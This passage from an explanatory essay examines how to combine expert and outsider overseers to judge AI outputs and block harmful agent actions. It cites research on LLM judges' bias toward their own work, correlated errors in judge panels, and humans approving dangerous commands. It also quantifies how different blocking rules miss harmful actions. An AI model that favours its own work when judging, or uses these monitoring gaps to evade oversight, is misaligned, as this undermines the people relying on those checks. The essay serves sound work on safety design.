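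NIH partly follows this design, since a few reviewers assess each application before the whole committee votes. But Li didn't compare it with a system in which the same person assesses and decides. Pombal and colleagues' results give the design some indirect support. Models' bias towards their own work was smaller when they judged one specific criterion at a time than when they chose the better of two whole answers, but it didn't disappear.

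Combining an expert with an outsider is the design that has been tested most directly on models. Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones. They estimated that a panel of *n* judges is worth *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. The six leading models were worth about 1.9 independent judges, and the mixed panel of eleven was worth about 3.8.

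More independent evidence didn't always produce better decisions. On the general test, a majority vote of the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three leading models from different companies. On 300 pairs about safety, the mixed panel was right more often, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Pombal and colleagues also found that a majority vote among five model families reduced self-preference without removing it. Including accurate judges contributed more to the reduction than including different families.

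A person may be a more independent outsider than another model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and cited a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But independence doesn't help if the person approves most dangerous commands, as the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts did.

How the two opinions are combined also matters. If the two overseers from the table of 10,000 actions make unrelated errors, letting either one block an action would miss 23% of the harmful actions and block 21% of the harmless ones. Requiring both to object would block only 0.2% of the harmless actions but miss 83% of the harmful ones. A more promising rule might let the outsider's objection trigger a check of the facts, such as listing the unmerged branches, before anyone decides.

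Collecting the expert's and the outsider's opinions separately may also be wise. In the experiments in *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, 369 grant evaluators saw scores that others had given and could then revise their own. How close the others' expertise was to the evaluator's made no measurable difference. But evaluators were more likely to lower their scores after seeing critical ones than to raise them after seeing favourable ones. An expert and an outsider who confer before deciding may therefore become more likely to refuse, even if the expert had good reason to approve.
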